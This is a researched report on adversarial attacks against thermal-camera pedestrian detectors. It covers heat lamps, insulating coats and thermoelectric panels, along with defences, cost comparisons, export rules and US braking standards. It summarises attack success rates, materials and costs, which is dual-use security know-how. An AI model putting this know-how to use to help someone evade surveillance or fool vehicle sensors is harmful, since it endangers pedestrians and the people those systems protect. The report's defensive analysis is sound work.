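*Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (2026) presents a possible defence for ordinary cameras. Their sensors include pixels that are permanently shielded from light, so the readings from those pixels should vary very little. Injected signals disturb the shielded pixels too, and in tests on several sensor models, at several angles and temperatures, their readings varied clearly more under attack. A thermal version would need its own tests, because any shield over a bolometer emits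 thermal radiation itself.

### Changing the processing

Bhupathiraju and colleagues designed a change to the camera's software for each of the three weaknesses. To protect equalisation, the program looks for the sharp spike that a very hot object produces in the distribution of readings and ignores it when assigning shades. In the invented example above, this would return the person to a shade of 223. With this fix and the lamp on, Faster R-CNN found a stationary pedestrian in 96.3 to 100% of images, depending on the distance. The fix changed very little in 565 driving images with natural heat sources such as sunlight.

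The paper's introduction reports that this change cuts the loss of average precision from 50% to 4%. The experiments on the defence instead give detection rates for one standing pedestrian, so the basis of the 4% is unclear. They do show that the camera can recover most of the lost contrast if it acts before reducing the image to 256 shades. Giving the detector the raw readings might have a similar effect, but the detector would need to be trained on them.

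For calibration, the program detects pixels whose running average keeps rising and stops updating them until the average falls again. This removed the false mark in a test with the Boson. The team had a pedestrian stand in front of the camera for five minutes to check that the program would not erase a real person. Faster R-CNN still detected the pedestrian with 92% confidence.

The program removes ghosts by finding extremely hot areas and darkening the point directly opposite each one. This suppressed every ghost in the team's test. People are not hot enough to trigger it, so two pedestrians on opposite sides of the picture would not erase each other. But if a real pedestrian stood opposite a hot exhaust pipe, the program might darken the pedestrian along with the ghost, and the team reports no test of this. For a fixed security camera, a lens hood could block many reflections without that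 risk, though it would narrow the view.

The three changes also affect one another. The loss of contrast that hides pedestrians also makes ghosts fainter, so correcting only the equalisation could make ghosts more visible. In their talk, Bhupathiraju and colleagues warn that correcting one weakness alone can strengthen another. The paper tests each correction separately and gives no results for a camera running all three in traffic.

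It also does not test an attacker who knows about the corrections and might use several heat sources, or one whose readings rise gradually. Aaryan and Zhou rate the processing changes as only a partial defence, because a heater that resembles a real warm object could still fool the detector. They base this judgement on how the corrections work, and did not repeat any of the thermal experiments.

Most buyers could not install the corrections themselves because the processing runs inside the camera. In the University of Florida's *Thermal cameras used in drones and robots can be tricked by heat*, Sara Rampazzi, whose group did the research, calls the problem "internal to the sensor", so the car or drone receives data that is already wrong. Her team reported the weaknesses to the manufacturers but did not expect a reply, because camera makers tend to keep their processing methods secret. A buyer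 may therefore have to test a camera with a hot object in view to find out whether its maker has fixed the problem.

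## Costs, equipment and evidence from deployed systems

A $20 heat lamp can disturb some thermal cameras, but hiding a particular person from them takes a garment or a patch. The case for infrared sensing depends on these costing an attacker much more than a printed shirt, and published figures only partly support this. The materials are cheap, and most of the extra expense is in skill, labour and testing, which a maker can pay for once and spread over many copies.

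### What an attacker pays

*Infrared Invisible Clothing* gives a manufacturing cost of less than $50 for a whole garment covered in aerogel insulation. Bluewin's *Are AI cameras overwhelmed by outfits like these?* lists printed T-shirts by the German brand Urban Privacy from €35. The comparison is rough because the T-shirt figure is a shop price and the shirts carry fake faces meant to confuse face recognition. Still, the price of materials would deter hardly anyone.

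Labour is harder to estimate because the sources disagree. Wei, Yu and Huang say the 2022 aerogel clothing took about ten hours to make. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that it took seven people 15 days. All five researchers from the 2022 study worked on this later paper, so they should know, but their figure may also cover the control outfits and failed attempts. Both groups were also promoting an easier design of their own. If the seven people worked full-time at $15 an hour, the labour would cost $12,600, about 250 times as much as the materials.

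The new design by Zhu, Huang and colleagues removes most of that work. It hides a few dozen insulating squares inside an ordinary coat and uses about 6% of the aerogel sheet the team bought. Finding the arrangement took about six hours on eight graphics cards of a type released in 2018. The team filmed eight volunteers turning on the spot 3, 5 and 7 metres from a thermal camera. They ran 6,000 images through YOLOv9, a much newer detector than those in most earlier thermal trials. The table shows the share of people YOLOv9 missed at a threshold of 0.7.

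| Clothing | Indoors | Outdoors |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coat | 7.1% | 8.4% |
| Squares in random places | 26.5% | 23.0% |
| Squares in optimised places | 80.1% | 76.9% |

An easier garment can still work well at close range, but its success rate fell quickly beyond 8 metres, and by about 20 percentage points when the wearer crossed their arms. The team also warns that the pattern becomes unclear in air above about 30 °C.

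The clothes that Zhu, Zeng and colleagues made from printed fabric and aluminium film are further evidence that special materials are unnecessary. The researchers call their design low-cost but give no price. Their paper also contains evidence that some materials are hard to obtain. The team wanted to compare its clothes with two earlier designs in the physical trial, but left both designs out because it lacked special materials such as low-emissivity film. One of them was the suit by Kim and colleagues, who had used a commercial window film. A laboratory that had built thermal attacks since 2021 could presumably have found a supplier with enough effort, so the lack of materials looks more like an inconvenience than a barrier.

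An attacker also needs to check the result, which takes only a phone for a printed pattern but a thermal camera for a thermal one. Both of these 2026 teams used professional thermal cameras. Li and colleagues tested their thermoelectric panel with a 160 × 120 pixel phone attachment, and SparkFun's *FLIR Radiometric Lepton Dev Kit V2* has an 80 × 60 pixel thermal camera and sells for $199.95. A cheap camera can confirm that the materials show up in infrared, but not how a detector would respond to a sharper image.

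Expertise probably adds more to the cost of an attack than equipment does. Zhu, Huang and colleagues built 3D models of a body and a coat from thermal photographs, and needed access to the detector's internals. *Thermal Topology Collapse* compares nine thermal attacks on pedestrian detectors, and lists four as white-box, meaning they need such access, and five, mostly later, as black-box, meaning they don't. Zhu, Zeng and colleagues have published their code, which saves an attacker much of the programming.

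The table compares a printed pattern with a thermal one. "Stated" figures come from researchers or sellers, and the estimates are rough.

| Cost | Printed pattern | Thermal pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Materials | Stated: finished T-shirts from €35. Estimate: under $1 for a paper sheet | Stated: under $50 for aerogel clothing |
| Making one | Estimate: minutes on paper, hours as clothing | Stated: half an hour for a small patch; ten hours, or 15 days for seven people, for the 2022 clothing |
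| Computing | Estimate: about the same as for a thermal pattern | Stated: six hours on eight graphics cards. Estimate: $5 to $24 to rent them |
| Test camera | Estimate: nothing beyond a phone | Stated: $200 for 80 × 60 pixels. Estimate: several thousand dollars for a professional model |
| Expertise | Estimate: some programming, with free detectors to test on | Estimate: the same, plus thermal photography and knowledge of materials |
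| Comfort | Estimate: like ordinary clothes | Estimate: warmer and stiffer, depending on the area covered |
| Visibility to people | Often conspicuous | From conspicuous (bulbs, silver film) to hidden under a coat |

Making the clothing more comfortable weakens the attack only slightly. In digital tests of the 2022 clothing, the researchers penalised patterns that used a lot of insulation, partly so that air could pass through the cloth. The strongest penalty reduced the covered area from 52.0% to 44.3% and weakened the attack by two points of average precision.

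Switching to infrared sensors could make an attacker harder for people to spot. A loud printed shirt attracts attention, while the 2026 coat looks ordinary. The warming and cooling patches that Wei and colleagues used in HOTCOLD Block are readily available and fit under clothing. *Thermal Topology Collapse* rates six of its nine attacks as concealed from the naked eye. However, a guard watching the thermal image would still see odd dark squares on the attacker's chest.

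### Why copies are cheaper

The cost of designing and testing a pattern falls on the first garment. If F is that one-off cost, m the cost of making each garment and n the number of garments, then:

cost per garment = F / n + m

Suppose the fixed cost F is $10,000 and the additional cost per garment m is $60. A single garment costs $10,060, but in a run of 500 each one costs $80. A thermal camera may therefore discourage someone working alone but do much less to stop a company that sells to many customers, as companies already do with printed clothing.

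A garment for sale has to work against detectors its designer has never seen. Zhu, Huang and colleagues tested this with real clothes. A pattern designed for YOLOv9 alone hid 19% to 50% of people from six other detectors. When the team designed a pattern for three detectors at once, the same six missed 57% to 68%. That may be good enough for a commercial product, but a customer who had to get past a particular camera would run a considerable risk of being detected.

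A new detector can also make a stock of existing patterns worthless, although Li and colleagues' thermoelectric panel can load a new one. When they retrained YOLOv5 on images of the panel's patterns, the attack's success rate in digital tests fell from 48.2% to 29.7%. They did not report designing new patterns against the retrained detector, which the reusable panel is meant to make cheap.

### What a defender pays

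Thermal cameras have become affordable, but the cheapest record very little detail.

| Camera | Resolution | Price | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SparkFun kit | 80 × 60 | $199.95 | Shop price, 2026 |
| Handheld camera used by Sahal and colleagues | 320 × 240 | About £400 | Price that researchers gave |
| Tura, for cars | 640 × 512 | About $300, perhaps $100 later | Targets for large orders |

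Teledyne FLIR, formerly FLIR, makes the thermal module in the SparkFun kit. Teledyne FLIR's *Lepton Micro LWIR Thermal Camera Modules for Handheld, Mobile, and IoT Devices* gives the price of this family as a tenth of that of traditional infrared cameras, and its maximum resolution as 160 × 120 pixels. The company launched the much sharper Tura in January (Teledyne FLIR, 2026). The Tura prices come from *Teledyne FLIR OEM Tura thermal ADAS* (2026), a video blogger's summary of a trade-show interview with the company, so they are weak evidence of what a carmaker would pay.

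If the SparkFun and Tura cameras both had a horizontal field of view of 42 degrees, a person 1.75 metres tall and 10 metres away would be about 18 pixels tall in the SparkFun image and 146 in the Tura image. The cheap SparkFun camera might be good enough for counting people in a room, but even without an attacker it would be a poor choice for a car park.

Export rules add paperwork and sometimes limit the choice of camera. Teledyne FLIR advertises its small modules as "ITAR free", meaning they fall outside the US rules for exporting military equipment, but they can still come under separate controls on civilian goods with military uses. Under long-standing US rules, cameras that take no more than nine images a second face lighter controls, so manufacturers often sell a slower version abroad. The lower rate matters little for a security camera, but a car travelling at 20 metres per second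 covers 2.2 metres between images at nine images a second, compared with 33 centimetres at Tura's maximum of 60.

The company also says its modules comply with the NDAA, a US defence law that bars federal agencies from buying surveillance equipment from certain Chinese manufacturers. Federal agencies may therefore be unable to buy the cheapest camera on the market.

### Aligning the cameras and training the detector

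Two cameras see the same person from slightly different places. The offset between the two images, in pixels, is approximately:

offset = f × b / Z

where b is the distance between the cameras, Z is the distance to the person, and f is the focal length of the lens in pixels. This matters most in cars. A thermal camera cannot look through a windscreen, so it may sit a metre away from the visible one. With Tura's resolution and a 42-degree view, f is about 834, and the person's position differs by 83 pixels at 10 metres but only 17 at 50 metres. No single fixed correction suits both distances. The software needs to know how far away the person is, for example from radar, or it has to run the two detectors separately.

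Buyers who can accept a coarse thermal image can avoid much of the alignment work. Vision Systems Design's *Lepton XDS* (2026) describes a module that combines a 160 × 120 thermal camera with a 5-megapixel visible one. The manufacturer aligns the two cameras at the factory, and their lenses sit close together, which keeps the baseline b small.

A detector also has to be trained to recognise people in thermal images. Teledyne FLIR's *Automotive Thermal Cameras for Safer ADAS and AEB* offers more than 26,000 free labelled thermal and visible images. This lowers the cost of starting, though an operator would still need images from its own site and seasons. Attackers also benefit, as the research behind the 2022 clothing, the 2026 coat and the thermoelectric panel all used free FLIR images to train the target detector and test the attack.

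Training against attacks can reduce accuracy on normal images more than it first seemed. Strack and colleagues added random patches to their training images and lost no accuracy on normal ones. Zhu, Huang and colleagues tried a similar method against their coat, adding random black patches to a tenth of the training images. This lowered the attack's digital success rate by only 9.2 points, from 86.4%. Raising the share to a fifth or more reduced accuracy on normal images by over 10%. The training may have worked less well than it did against small patches because the coat's pattern covers most of the upper body.

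### False alarms

Teledyne FLIR says a thermal camera could reduce unnecessary emergency braking by helping to confirm what the other sensors detect. That is plausible if the system requires confirmation before it brakes, but not if a thermal detection alone can trigger the brakes. The company gives no false-alarm rates for either arrangement.

Unnecessary braking is already a problem without thermal cameras or attackers. Land Line's *NHTSA*, an article in a magazine for truck drivers, reports that US regulators opened an investigation in 2023 into false braking by certain Freightliner trucks, after 18 complaints. Some of the trucks stopped completely in their lane. Drivers have also blamed the shadows of bridges and guardrails on bends for false braking. A carmaker adding a sensor for security would have to show that the sensor doesn't make false braking worse.

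### Cars, drones and fences

Companies adopted thermal cameras mainly to find people and animals in the dark. Bhupathiraju and colleagues list Zoox, Nuro, Waymo Via and Adastec among the self-driving vehicle developers that have included them, and DJI and Skydio among the drone makers that use them for avoiding obstacles. They cite night, fog and heavy rain as the reasons. Teledyne FLIR adds glare from headlights and the sun, but doesn't mention adversarial patterns as a reason to buy.

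Most thermal cameras in cars have been part of systems that warn the driver. Teledyne FLIR says it has made more than one million modules for such systems over 20 years. If a pattern fools one of these systems, the driver loses a warning but can still brake. In a self-driving taxi, there may be nobody watching the road. Zoox uses several thermal cameras on each of its self-driving taxis, alongside other sensors.

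The manufacturer advises against using a thermal camera to replace other sensors. It says thermal images complement visible cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. A car with all four kinds of sensor has more ways to detect a pedestrian than the two-camera systems in most attack studies, so an attacker who fools the cameras may still have to fool the radar.

Tura's one explicit security feature is that the camera and the car's computer authenticate their connection to each other. This makes it harder to plug in a false camera, but it would not stop a hot object in front of the lens. Teledyne FLIR also presents operation without a shutter as an advantage, since the picture never pauses. Bhupathiraju and colleagues found their afterimages in cameras that calibrate without a shutter, including the company's Boson, which is part of its development kit for carmakers.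 They did not test Tura, so Teledyne FLIR would need to show whether it has the same weakness.

Security firms use thermal cameras with automated detection along fences and other perimeters, where they save the cost of lighting. According to Bhupathiraju and colleagues, fixed cameras of this kind more often have a shutter. They should therefore be less prone to afterimages from the scene, though they briefly stop recording when the shutter closes. Smaller modules are used for tasks such as counting the people in a building, which someone wearing an adversarial coat would have little reason to evade.

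### Night braking rules in the United States

Carmakers may adopt thermal cameras more because of a safety rule than because of adversarial attacks. In May 2024 the US road safety agency, NHTSA, issued a standard for automatic emergency braking. National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* explains that new cars and light trucks must detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness, and brake for them automatically at up to 45 mph (72 km/h). In November 2024 the agency clarified the requirements for warning signals and corrected an error in one of the pedestrian tests, according to the Federal Register's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024).

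The deadline for most manufacturers to meet the automatic emergency braking standard is still 1 September 2029. On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving it to 1 September 2031, citing tests in which 2025 models had trouble at high speed and in poor light (CollisionWeek, *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline*, 2026). Some trade publications, including FenderBender in *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years*, describe the extension as decided, although the text of the FenderBender article refers to a proposed rule. A car industry lawsuit against the standard is also pending.

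The standard sets the result a car must achieve and leaves the choice of sensors to the manufacturer. Thermal cameras can help a car meet it. Teledyne FLIR reports that a research car with a thermal camera passed every test that the engineering firm VSI Labs conducted under the standard, by day and by night, while three leading 2024 systems each failed at least one night test. In a separate set of 35 runs, a car with thermal cameras stopped in time on every run. However, the company was promoting its own product, and 35 successes are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 8%. The tests also used dummies without adversarial patterns, so a car can pass without any protection against them.

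Cost may still keep thermal cameras out of ordinary cars. Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a translated Reuters report, gives NHTSA's earlier estimate that the standard would cost $354 million a year, or about $22 per vehicle for roughly 16 million new vehicles. A $300 thermal camera would cost almost 14 times that amount, and even a $100 camera would cost more than four times as much. Carmakers therefore have a strong incentive to meet the standard with better software and the sensors they already use, and the proposed delay would give them more time to try.

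Adversarial clothing is also a less obvious threat to a braking car than to a security camera. A car at 45 mph needs about 25 metres to stop on a dry road, excluding reaction time, whereas the 2026 coat worked well only within about 8 metres. A car with a similar thermal camera should detect the wearer before the pattern becomes effective. Few people want to be invisible to an approaching car, and somebody who wants to cause a crash would find a heat lamp more useful, or the infrared projection on road signs that Zimmer and colleagues built for under $50.

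### Printed clothing on sale

Printed adversarial clothing is now on sale, mostly as a protest against surveillance. Besides Urban Privacy's shirts, Bluewin describes knitwear by the Italian label Cap_able, from €560, with patterns designed to make detectors report animals instead of a person. It also mentions the Urban Ghost coat, which has infrared lamps in the hood to dazzle night-vision cameras. A thermal camera would not record the lamps' light, but it might show them as warm spots.

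The best-known new design is a flowery green and pink shirt by the Berlin artist Simon Weckert. He made it in response to police cameras that use software to recognise people and objects at Kottbusser Tor, a busy square and underground station. PetaPixel's *This Hawaiian Shirt Tricks AI Surveillance Cameras Into Thinking You’re Not Human* describes how he tried out patterns on a computer and then tested the shirt on YOLO.

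In *This 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras*, the journalist Koebler (2026) describes standing in front of Weckert's camera while a screen showed a green box marked "PERSON" around him. The box disappeared each time he held up the shirt and came back when he took it away. This shows the effect is real under the conditions of the demonstration. But Weckert had chosen the camera and the software, Koebler was holding the shirt instead of wearing it, and the article gives no distances, miss rates or comparison with an ordinary shirt.

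Weckert does not promise that the shirt works at Kottbusser Tor, because the police have not said which software they use. He plans a new pattern for each new version of YOLO, but a customer could not tell when a software update had made the shirt useless.

Independent evidence for the other products is thin too. Jennifer Bell, a fashion researcher in Nottingham quoted by Bluewin, says that hardly any have been tested under real conditions. The Week's *Adversarial clothing could be the new trend* cites a warning that a controlled test on one object detector can't prove a garment will defeat face recognition in public. Detecting people and recognising faces are different tasks, so a shirt that removes the "person" box may leave the wearer's face readable, and one covered in fake faces may not affect a person detector.

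An outside group could test these products cheaply. Several people would walk past common cameras in the adversarial shirt, an ordinary shirt with a busy pattern and a plain shirt, and the group would count how often the cameras failed to detect them in each. Adding a thermal camera to the test would cost a few hundred dollars.

### Hiding from a person and hiding from software

Thermal concealment has a much longer record in warfare. Armies use insulating cloaks and nets to reduce the heat that reaches an enemy's camera, and heated decoys to draw enemy fire. In 2011 the arms manufacturer BAE Systems demonstrated Adaptiv, which uses temperature-changing panels on the side of an armoured vehicle to make it blend into the background or look like a car through an infrared sight. In 2023 Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's digital minister, publicised a cloak intended to hide soldiers from the thermal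 cameras on Russian drones.

These devices are evidence that people will go to some trouble to defeat thermal cameras when the stakes are high. They are much weaker evidence about detectors, because they usually have to deceive a soldier or drone pilot looking at a screen. They fool a human viewer by making the target blend in or resemble something else, but a detector may respond to quite different features of the image.

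The experiments on clothing show that hiding a person's heat can be very different from fooling a detector. *Infrared Invisible Clothing* notes that conventional insulation and cooling seldom remove a person's heat completely, since even the breath is warm. Of its four outfits, the fully insulated one was closest to a military cloak, but it had about a third of the optimised pattern's effect on the detector. In simulations by Zhu, Huang and colleagues, adding two-thirds more insulation to the coat lowered its success rate slightly, from 86.4% to 83.7%, although more insulation should normally make the wearer harder for a human viewer to see.

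In a thermal image, someone in the optimised coat has a warm head, hands and legs, with a strange set of dark squares in between. A guard looking at the image would notice the wearer at once, even though the detector reports an empty scene. A security system is therefore harder to beat with this kind of clothing if a guard watches the full thermal image rather than only what the software has flagged.

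Decoys that fool people may be more likely than cloaks to fool software too. A heated dummy with the right shape and temperature gives a detector much the same input as a real target, and needs no adversarial pattern. Bhupathiraju and colleagues used plain human outlines to make detectors report pedestrians who weren't there. Trials with human viewers can't show whether a particular cloak or decoy works against the automated targeting software that some drones now carry.

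### What a lack of reported attacks can show

The studies of thermal adversarial patterns describe trials by the researchers who made the patterns. None reports anyone using such a pattern against a working security system or a car.

This is weak evidence of how often people use them to hide. A successful attack triggers no alarm, and an operator who later finds a burglary may blame the missed detection on distance, weather or a poor camera. The 2026 coat would not look suspicious to a witness either. Police and companies also have reasons not to disclose such failures.

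If nobody uses patterns that fool thermal cameras today, the reason may be that attackers have little need for them, not that they are difficult to make. Few places rely on a thermal camera alone, and an intruder can often stay out of view, cover the lens or come in with a crowd. If more operators switched to thermal cameras because of printed clothing, attackers would have more reason to make clothing that fools them, so attack rates from before the switch would be a poor guide to rates after it.

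For attacks that create false objects, a lack of reports would be stronger evidence that the attacks are rare. When a car brakes for a pedestrian who isn't there, its driver or passengers can complain, as the Freightliner drivers did. Frequent attacks with heat lamps would probably lead to such complaints, although investigators might blame a faulty sensor.

Operators could learn more by checking their own systems' misses. A building with door sensors, for instance, could compare the people who came in with those its cameras detected, and review the recordings of everyone the software missed. If 1,000 randomly chosen misses included nobody with a visible or thermal adversarial pattern, the operator could be 95% confident that such patterns caused less than about 0.3% of the misses at that site.
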